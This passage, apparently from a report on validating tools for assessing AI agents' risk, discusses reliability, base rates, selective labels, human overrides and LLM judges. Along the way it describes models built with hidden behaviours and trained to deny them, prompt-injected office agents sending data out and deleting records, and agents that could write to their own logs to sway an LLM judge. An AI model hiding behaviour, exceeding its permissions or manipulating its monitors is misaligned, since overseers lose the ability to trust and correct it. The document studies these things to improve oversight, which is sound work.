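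Differences in strictness between assessors count as noise here because assessors compare each system with a fixed threshold. If they only had to rank the systems, an assessor who was equally strict about all of them would not change the order. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the reliability formula for rankings, and treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. One of its safety measures reached only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

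The same could happen with 30 files that all lie near the threshold. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes dependability in essay scoring as a property of the design and the population as well as the instrument. The comparison with the unaided group is therefore more informative than the figure alone, because both groups rate the same files.

The researchers should state beforehand what would count as failure. I would suggest any of these results on the near-threshold files:

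- The average of two assessors is not more dependable with the tool than without it, or the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.
- Its dependability with the tool is below 0.70.
- Assessors with the tool are worse than the others at telling the altered files from the originals.

The invented tool above would narrowly fail at 0.67. If training removed all differences in strictness, the noise would fall to 40 and a pair of assessors would reach 50 / (50 + 20) = 0.71.

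A narrow pass would need repeating, because 30 files is a small sample. Allowing for the usual chance error in the estimated file variance, the true value behind the 0.67 could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.78. More assessors would hardly narrow that range, but more files would. To see how large an effect the method finds by chance, analysts should also run the same calculation on simulated ratings that lack the effect, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) recommends.

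### Accuracy when serious harm is rare

Suppose 2% of the agents that come up for assessment would cause serious harm if everyone left them alone. The tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful agents, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Would cause harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
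| Cleared | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 16%, are right, which is much worse than "90% accurate" suggests. The tool could still be worth using, because the office agent's owner set a threshold of about 3% for restricting access. A flagged agent, at 16%, is well above that threshold, and a cleared one, at 0.2%, is well below it. The same alarm would not justify a step with a threshold of 80%, such as withdrawing the server agent in the earlier ladder.

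The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure here. The tool gives the correct verdict for 900 of the 1,000 agents, while a tool that cleared every agent would be correct for 980.

False alarms can also wear people out, and an engineer who gets too many will start closing alerts unread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model issued alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

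To measure accuracy directly, researchers would have to let assessed agents run and count the harms. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that validation studies in medicine should have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At a 2% base rate, researchers would have to leave 5,000 to 10,000 agents alone until 100 to 200 of them caused serious harm, which no responsible researcher would do.

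A company may instead point to its record. Suppose assessors cleared 60 agents and none caused harm. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 3/n for the true rate of an event that has not occurred in n cases. For 60 agents the upper limit is about 5%, so the record is compatible with one in twenty cleared agents being dangerous.

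The record also provides almost no evidence that the tool helped. If 2% of agents are harmful, there is a 30% chance that 60 agents picked at random would all be harmless (0.98⁶⁰). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, which matters for agents with incomplete logs.

### Substitutes for serious harm

Since researchers can't wait for disasters, they have to test the tool against something else.

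Assessors can apply the tool to a past case using only the information available at the time. For example, they might receive what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and decide whether the evaluation should continue. The outcomes are real, but there are few such cases and many assessors will recognize them. Researchers also tend to pick cases that ended badly. Unless they include similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, a tool that always recommended stopping would get a perfect score.

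**Models with a known flaw.** Researchers can plant a flaw in a model, so they know the right answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the most effective aid, in which another model wrote varied openings for the tested model to continue.

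The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its flaw. With that aid, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The aid helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Validating the tool only on models trained on documents would greatly overstate its sensitivity, and nobody knows which group a model with a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

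All 56 models are flawed, so to measure false alarms, researchers would have to add sound models without telling assessors how many. Even then, assessors may look harder when they find flaws in half the models than when they find them in one in fifty.

Assessors can forecast later test results or incidents, and researchers can grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An assessor who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.04 if it doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

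The rule works badly for rare events. In the example with 1,000 agents, someone who said "2%" every time would average a score of 0.0196. Someone who used the tool and said 16% for flagged agents and 0.2% for cleared ones would average 0.0172. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand forecasts. Assessors should therefore forecast more common events, such as whether an agent will exceed its permissions in its next 1,000 tasks. But someone who predicts these well may still be poor at predicting disasters.

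A fuller investigation, by a team with access to all the logs and several weeks to read them, can check what assessors concluded in a day. But the team's verdict is also a judgment, and it may share the assessors' blind spots. Experts can also disagree with each other. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

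The choice of cases to investigate can also distort the result. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it back to 1983. If the team investigated only the 116 flagged agents, it would find 18 dangerous ones, all of which the tool had caught, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. To find the two that the tool missed, the team would have to investigate cleared agents too. A random sample would do, but it would have to be large, because only one cleared agent in 442 is dangerous.

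These weaknesses are different enough that good results on several substitutes would be much more convincing than an excellent result on one.

### Outcomes that intervention hides

Once a company acts on the tool's results, its records become misleading. Suppose it restricts all 116 flagged agents and the restrictions work. The 18 dangerous agents among them then do no harm, while two of the 884 cleared agents do. Comparing the two groups afterward would make the flagged agents look safer.

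Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while helping a lender evaluate an automated system. When loan officers had approved an application that the system would have rejected, the records showed whether the borrower repaid, but when they had rejected one that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to check because no loan had been made.

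Without further assumptions, such records give only a range for the share of agents that are dangerous. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 116 restricted agents might have caused harm, so the share among the 1,000 could be from 0.2% to 11.8%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out similar ranges for the most severe losses and uses them to identify which missing outcomes are most worth collecting.

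In medicine, treatment decisions can hide how a patient would otherwise have recovered. As a partial remedy, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about those hidden outcomes and evaluates these cases separately from the certain ones. AI testers can do better by running a copy of the restricted agent with its old permissions in a simulated company, although the copy might recognize the simulation and behave differently.

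A company could also randomly assign borderline agents to be either restricted or only monitored more closely. This is defensible when the worst outcome is minor, such as calendar errors, but not when an agent could lose a hospital's records.

### Why a validation expires

Validation on one group of systems may not carry over to later ones. Van Calster and colleagues argue that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually an unstated one. Their clearest example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, in data on 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011:

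| | Predicted death rate | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

EuroSCORE was no worse at ranking patients by risk, but its predicted rate went from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. An AI assessment tool could fail in the same way. It might still rank agents correctly while a predicted risk of 6% no longer matched the actual risk, which matters when the threshold is 3%.

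Heart surgery took ten years to change that much, but AI developers release new models every few months. New models may detect tests that earlier models did not, or fail in a way that no item covers, as when OpenAI's agents organized themselves through a message board. The content and reliability results should stay valid longer than the accuracy results because they depend more on the assessors and the form. After each major release, researchers could repeat the accuracy tests with new flawed models and have assessors rate ten new files. The tool's accuracy would be treated as unproven until they had done both.

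Validation in one workplace may also fail to carry over to another. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumors in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere, and all the prediction models did better at the specialist centers. A tool tested inside an AI company might do worse for a small firm with one office agent. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may mistake the word "validated" for approval. A label such as "tested on 40 office agents, most recently in March" would be harder to misread.

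### Usefulness: do decisions get better?

An accurate tool may not improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk assessment tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when it was available and 70% when it wasn't, but the rate of wrong decisions stayed the same. Always following the tool would have produced worse decisions, because it recommended cash bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. These are interim results from one county, but *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

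Psychiatric wards have had better results with short checklists. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* describes a Swiss-led trial, published in 2008, of the Brøset Violence Checklist, in which violent events fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27%. The fall in coercion means that staff did not prevent violence simply by restraining more people. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* cites three randomized trials of such checklists with reductions of 30% to 70%.

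No one has tested why the checklists did better, but one plausible reason is that they lead directly to action. Nurses check for six signs, such as confusion or verbal threats, and are meant to take preventive measures immediately if the score is 3 or more. A judge who gets a risk score has to work out what to do with it. If so, an AI tool's usefulness may depend more on linking its ratings to a default step than on exactly which items it includes.

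A trial for AI could use a stepped-wedge design, in which all teams eventually get the tool but start at different, randomly chosen times. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* used this design to evaluate a structured tool in a Danish forensic hospital. The study lasted five years and included 50 patients, but a trial of AI agents would have to involve many more cases and finish within months.

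Where one organization assesses many agents, it could instead decide at random, case by case, whether assessors use the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this gets around much of the selective labels problem. Suppose assessors judge 500 agents with the tool and 500 without it:

| | Restricted | Left alone, no harm | Left alone, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50 | 444 | 6 |
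| With the tool | 60 | 438 | 2 |

Nobody can observe how many of the restricted agents were harmless, but the difference between the groups can be estimated because agents were assigned at random. Each group should contain about the same number of harmless agents, so if six fewer were left alone in the tool group, about six more must have been restricted there. The tool therefore prevented four harms and added about six needless restrictions.

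If a miss costs $500,000 and a needless restriction costs $10,000, as assumed for the server agent, the net gain is 4 × $500,000 − 6 × $10,000 = $1.94 million, or $3,880 per agent. The tool would be worth using if it added less than $3,880 to the cost of an assessment. However, the difference between six harms and two could easily be luck, so a real trial would need to include more agents or measure a more common outcome, such as unauthorized messages.

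The calculation also assumes that the tool affects outcomes only through the decision. This assumption is false if an assessment leads an administrator to protect the file histories, unless the researchers count such repairs as part of the decision.

### Minimum results for advisory and binding use

In advisory use, assessors have to complete the form but may decide as they see fit. In binding use, the company has to take the resulting step unless a senior person records an override. Binding use needs stronger evidence because fewer people are in a position to correct the tool's mistakes. These minimum results are a proposal:

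| Stage | Advisory use | Binding use |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A Delphi study, and interviews after which no item is still commonly misread | The same, with people whom the agents could harm on the panel |
| Reliability | None of the three failures listed earlier | Dependability of at least 0.90 for the group whose verdict binds, in two independent studies |
| Accuracy | At least as many flaws found as by unaided assessors, with no more false alarms | At least 90% of flaws found on two substitutes, including flaws implanted by a method the designers had not seen |
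| Usefulness | Assessments finished in time for the decision | A randomized trial in which the harm prevented outweighs the needless restrictions and the extra work |
| Expiry | Reviewed once a year | Binding status lapses with each new model generation until new tests succeed |

The psychologist Jum Nunnally recommended the figure of 0.90 in a 1978 textbook for tests on which important decisions depend. With the invented variances above, reaching that figure would take nine assessors. As for accuracy, a tool that found 54 of 60 implanted flaws would meet the 90% standard, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 96%.

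Few companies could meet the binding standard soon, but a standard that strict is appropriate for withdrawing a system. A short pause can be held to a lower standard because the company can undo it. The four escalation findings lead only to a short pause, and they rest on facts that assessors can usually check. A company could reasonably make the pause rule binding once the reliability study showed that assessors agree on when the findings apply.

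The advisory standard is deliberately modest. Companies already rely on unaided assessors who have passed none of these tests, so a tool that makes their judgments more consistent and no less accurate would be an improvement.

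## What can go wrong when the tool is used

A tool that met all these standards could still fail in daily use. Assessors in a validation study know that researchers are watching, and they have no product to release. In ordinary work, they may skip the form, accept its default step without thinking, or fill it in to fit a decision a manager has already made. A company may also let an LLM judge do some of the rating, which introduces its own errors.

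### Ignoring, deferring and combining

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 children's-services workers in Britain and the United States about three tools that flag or score children at risk. The tools draw on records such as school attendance and earlier contact with child protection. Nine workers combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it; some did more than one of these. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool, so they could only describe what they would do.

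People's descriptions of their own practice also may not match what they do. The worker who deferred had said earlier in the interview that she would not let even five risk flags decide a case. When Snow described a case in which the worker had met a child with five flags and had no worries about them, the worker said she would investigate immediately.

The designers of such tools recommend combining them with professional judgment, but seven of the nine workers who did so also showed signs of bias. Snow told them about a boy whom the tool rated low-risk apart from poor school attendance. The week before, colleagues had closed an almost identical case, and that child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several workers said the other case would make them more cautious with the boy. Some of this caution may be sensible, since a missed case is weak evidence that the tool misses similar cases.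 But the workers talked about being "worried", and one thought the memory would affect her subconsciously. Someone assessing an office agent the week after a widely reported AI incident could easily react the same way.

Most of the workers who ignored their tool knew little about it. One said "I have no clue" when Snow asked how it produced a score. Another visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged and learned there that the child had died. Workers who combined the tool with their own judgment had often had a chance to suggest improvements to it. A company could offer the same chance with little effort by letting assessors propose changes to items and anchors, though 13 interviews can't show that being consulted made people use the tool.

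### Whether overrides help

The proposed tool lets assessors override its default step, and the evidence on whether overriding helps is mixed. The most favorable evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when the county's screening tool displayed some wrong risk scores, and finds that workers appropriately overrode it in many of those cases. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research showing that overrides also reduced racial bias in the tool's recommendations. The workers did this even though the county had told them little about how the tool worked, and they made a "game" of figuring it out together.

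Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who overrides the tool may simply prefer to release more people, which is not a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% the tool rated safest would have missed a court date or been arrested again. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated those outcomes using results from other judges, who had received similar cases more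 or less at random.

On average, judges' overrides of the tool raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and in similar cases, but they differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

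The contrast with Allegheny County is probably partly because the call workers there were correcting wrong scores, while the bail tool was working as intended and left less to correct. Even for bail there is no general answer, because in the Wisconsin trial discussed earlier, always following the tool would have led to worse decisions than the judge's.

The bail results mean a company can't identify its good assessors by how often they override. It would have to track how each person's overrides turned out, which is feasible for bail judges but not for someone who overrides the default on five AI agents a year. The tool's requirement to cite a specific fact is more practical, and it fits the finding that the better judges used relevant information the bail tool did not have.

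A recommendation can also influence people by protecting them from blame. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a bad decision if they followed a recommendation. If that is right, a default step of "continue until the next assessment" could make assessors more willing to clear an agent they have doubts about.

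Recommendations did not make judges treat defendants uniformly either. Some judges followed them more closely than others, and Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail.

### Pressure inside an AI company

Assessors who work for an AI developer know how a pause would hurt their colleagues, and the people who want the release may also decide their promotions. Outside assessors have less to lose by recommending a pause, but the developer still chooses what they see and whether to invite them back, which was a concern for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. A regulator with its own right of access would be less dependent on the developer, if it could hire people able to do the work.

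Deadlines also distort ratings. If the launch is on Friday and an assessor needs two more weeks to find out what the logs record, she becomes the reason for the delay, so she is tempted to write "moderate concern" when she should write "cannot be assessed". To check for this, the company can have a second assessor rate the same file without seeing her ratings. If first ratings become more lenient than second ratings as launch dates approach, the deadline is probably affecting the first ratings.

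The second assessor has to rate the system without seeing the first assessor's answer, because people defer to answers they have already seen. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. But an independent second rating can't make up for missing evidence. If the testers ran out of time, both assessors will lack the same results. In a small company, both will also know the launch date, which may sway their ratings.

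Developers can also train against the items once they know them. Item 3 of the proposed tool requires 300 clean runs for a rating of low concern, and an agent that oversteps in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of completing them. But if a team keeps adjusting the agent's instructions and tests 20 versions that all still overstep in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 300 clean runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team would submit that version in good faith, although it is no safer than the others.

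Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that rotating the test cases, the usual countermeasure, is not enough, because a set of cases stops being independent once its results start guiding revisions. If a developer learns after every round which cases its agent failed and fixes those, the agent gradually adapts to the kind of case the assessors like to write. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reserving some cases for the release decision alone, or limiting in advance how much feedback the developer gets from repeated tests. But a developer who hears only that its agent failed will find it harder to fix the problem.

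The hardest abuse to detect is filling in the form backward. For example, if a manager has promised a customer the agent by Monday, the assessor might start from "continue" and look for ratings that lead to it. The result looks more rigorous than a plain opinion would, so in this case the tool makes things worse. Recording the time of each rating would help, and so would publishing the reasons for the ratings, because outsiders could compare them with what happened later.

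Publicity has limits too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing competitive elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterward, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An election is a crude form of scrutiny, and a written explanation that experts can check may work better, but assessors who expect criticism may still choose whatever is easiest to defend.

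### An LLM judge with a different scale

LLM judges have no career incentives and can read every transcript, so companies will want to use them as assessors, but their scores may not mean the same thing as a human expert's. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FUSE* while comparing how 12 commercial models respond to dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. Their "defense" score measures how well a model resists while a simulated attacker escalates its requests over five rounds, and their "harm" score measures how usable the dangerous content is when a model complies. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The main LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

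Three experts scored 50 conversations for defense and 50 answers for harm, without knowing which model had produced them or how the LLM judge had scored them. The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.912 for defense and 0.853 for harm. The LLM judge ranked the conversations and answers in roughly the same order as the experts (rank correlations of 0.78 for defense and 0.63 for harm), but its scores were 23.8 points higher on defense and 18.4 points higher on harm.

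These offsets matter little for ranking models but a great deal for a fixed cutoff:

| | Experts' average | LLM judge's average | Invented rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense (higher is safer) | 59 | 82.5 | Restrict below 70 | The experts' scores lead to a restriction, the LLM judge's do not |
| Harm (higher is worse) | 42 | 60 | Restrict above 50 | The LLM judge's scores lead to a restriction, the experts' do not |

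The LLM judge's averages are too high on both scales, which makes it too lenient on one and too strict on the other.

The offset varies, so subtracting 23.8 from every defense score would not correct it. It was 17 points for conversations that the LLM judge called safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for unsafe ones. After the subtraction, the unsafe conversations, which an assessor most needs to get right, would still score about 16 points too high. The offset also depended on which company made the model being scored. On harm, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from OpenAI's models 7.9 points above the average of five other LLM judges, but answers from other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it.

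Jin and colleagues conclude that their LLM judge can rank models but cannot measure absolute risk. Their data support this, and it matters because an intervention threshold is an absolute standard. A company that wants to use an LLM judge near a threshold would first need experts to score a sample of cases in that region, and to do so again whenever the judge changes. Even a small change can matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of software that writes medical notes, in which rewording only the LLM judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

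Human experts' scores can also fall on different sides of a fixed cutoff. In the FUSE study, one of the three experts was stricter and averaged 51 on defense, while the others averaged 62 and 63. With a cutoff of 60, they would have split two to one on the average conversation, even though their ICC was above 0.9.

### Three LLM judges, one mistake

LLM judges did poorly when Modgil asked them to decide when to interrupt an agent, but they seem better at grading what an agent has already done. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, July 2026) proposed a seven-level scale for the severity of an agent's actions. Level 0 is no harm, level 3 is an irreversible action that affects only the user, level 4 is an action that affects someone else, level 5 is giving someone new access, and level 6 is an escalating chain of harmful actions.

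The scale was tested on office agents that had read documents containing an attacker's hidden instructions. A program assigned a level to each run by applying fixed rules to the agent's actions. Three LLM judges from different companies then graded 188 of the runs from a plain description of what the agent had done. The judges agreed very well (alpha = 0.91), yet all three gave level 4 to every run that the program had placed at level 6. In these runs the agent was told to send information to an outsider and then delete something, but the judges graded only the sending.

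There were only three such runs, so this is weak evidence of a general blind spot. The instruction to score "the single worst outcome" may also be partly responsible, since it discourages LLM judges from looking for chains. The scale is also unclear on this point. Level 6 requires severity to rise from one step to the next, but Owiredu-Ashley's table puts an e-mail to an outsider at level 4 and a deletion at level 3. An LLM judge's answer could therefore be defensible if it applied the definition literally.

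Whichever side was right, the alpha of 0.91 did not reveal the problem. LLM judges trained on similar text may well misread things in the same way. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of software that advises pediatricians, in which LLM judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a simple pass or fail, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. A panel of several models matched the physicians no better than the best single model did.

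Human assessors can also make the same mistake, but a company can correct for that by choosing assessors with different training and experience. It is harder to know whether two language models differ in the ways that matter. A practical safeguard is for people to read a random sample of the cases that all the LLM judges cleared. Reviewing only the cases where the judges disagreed would have missed all three chains. The proposed tool's rule that any deleted record goes to a senior person would also catch such a chain, as long as someone checks for deletions separately.

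### Language models as assessors of offenders

Several researchers have had language models do the work of psychologists and parole boards, which is closer to a full assessment than scoring one answer. The most informative study, Laqueur and Copus (2026) in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, had seven language models estimate the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. It compared their estimates with those of a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 variables from official records. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the statistical model without being trained for the task.

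This result is striking in a field where formulas have usually matched or beaten clinicians since the 1950s, but it has two weaknesses. The best of seven models on 113 cases will tend to look somewhat better than it is, because luck partly determines which one comes first. GPT-5 also read what people said at their hearings, which the official records leave out, so some of its advantage may come from better information rather than better judgment.

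Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. This is a serious problem for a structured tool, which depends on recorded reasons. Maya and Tom could resolve their dispute about the logs because each could say what the rating was based on. If an LLM judge's stated reason did not produce its rating, correcting the reason may not fix the rating.

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared three criminologists with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on ten invented cases, using the framework of the HCR-20. The language models rated the risk higher, averaging 3.4 out of 5 compared with the criminologists' 2.8, and agreed with one another more (an ICC of 0.79 compared with 0.56). They gave more weight to past violence, while the criminologists gave more to recent improvement. In one case, a criminologist cited six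 months of better impulse control, while Claude cited the recurring violence.

The cases were invented, so nobody can say whether the experts or the language models were right. The models were September 2024 versions and did not have the HCR-20 manual. The published figures also need care, because they put 7.7% of the language models' 30 ratings at the lowest level, which would be 2.3 ratings, not a whole number. The study is best read as another example of language models agreeing with one another while applying a different standard from the experts.

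Another pilot, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compares the same three products with human decisions in 150 parole cases. Given how the bail judges performed, matching a human decision is weak evidence of accuracy.

Little of this carries over directly to assessing AI agents. Researchers can check predictions about parolees against rearrest records for thousands of people, but few agents have a known outcome. Language models' training data also contains a great deal about human offenders, but much less about agents released last month. An agent can also write to its own log, and so could influence an LLM judge that evaluates the log.

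The most promising use of language models is the narrow task of filling in factual items, such as whether an agent used a login that nobody had given it. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a prototype that applies the TRAP-18, a structured tool for terrorism risk, and builds on earlier work in which language models coded the tool's indicators, a similar task, about as reliably as experts. A person can check each factual answer against the transcript, and assessors can still make the summary judgment.

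### When the LLM judge becomes part of the intervention

Even an LLM judge that does well on all these tests can become unreliable because of how a company uses it. In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues argued that an LLM judge becomes part of the intervention once a team uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model. The team then favors whatever the judge scores highly, including any errors the judge misses.

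Software that writes up a patient's visit might leave out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. LLM judges are bad at noticing such omissions. Across eight designs, they were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. If a team keeps whichever prompt the judges score highest, omissions may persist or become more common even as the scores improve.

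The same thing could happen to the server agent. Suppose its owner compares two sets of instructions over 200 runs each, using an LLM judge that overlooks deleted logs. With the old instructions, the agent misbehaves in four runs, and the judge catches all four. With the new ones, it misbehaves in eight runs, but the judge catches only two, because in the other six the agent only deletes a log. Misbehavior appears to have halved when it has doubled, so the owner adopts the new instructions.

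Something similar happened in a test of medical advice cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues. A prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one LLM judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

They therefore want a separate test of every change based on an LLM judge's scores. Assessors who had no part in developing the judge or choosing the new version would compare that version with the old one, on cases not used during development. They would not know which version they were reading or how the judge had scored it. The standard for acceptance would be set beforehand. The amount of testing should depend on how much harm the change could do and how easily the company could reverse it. New wording for the office agent's meeting requests might need an afternoon's comparison,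 while new instructions for paying invoices would need much more.

The argument also applies when people fill in the assessment tool. If a company tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best ratings on the sixteen items, those ratings are no longer an independent check on the agent, because they helped to select it. Other assessors would have to rate that version again, using new cases, before anyone relied on the result.
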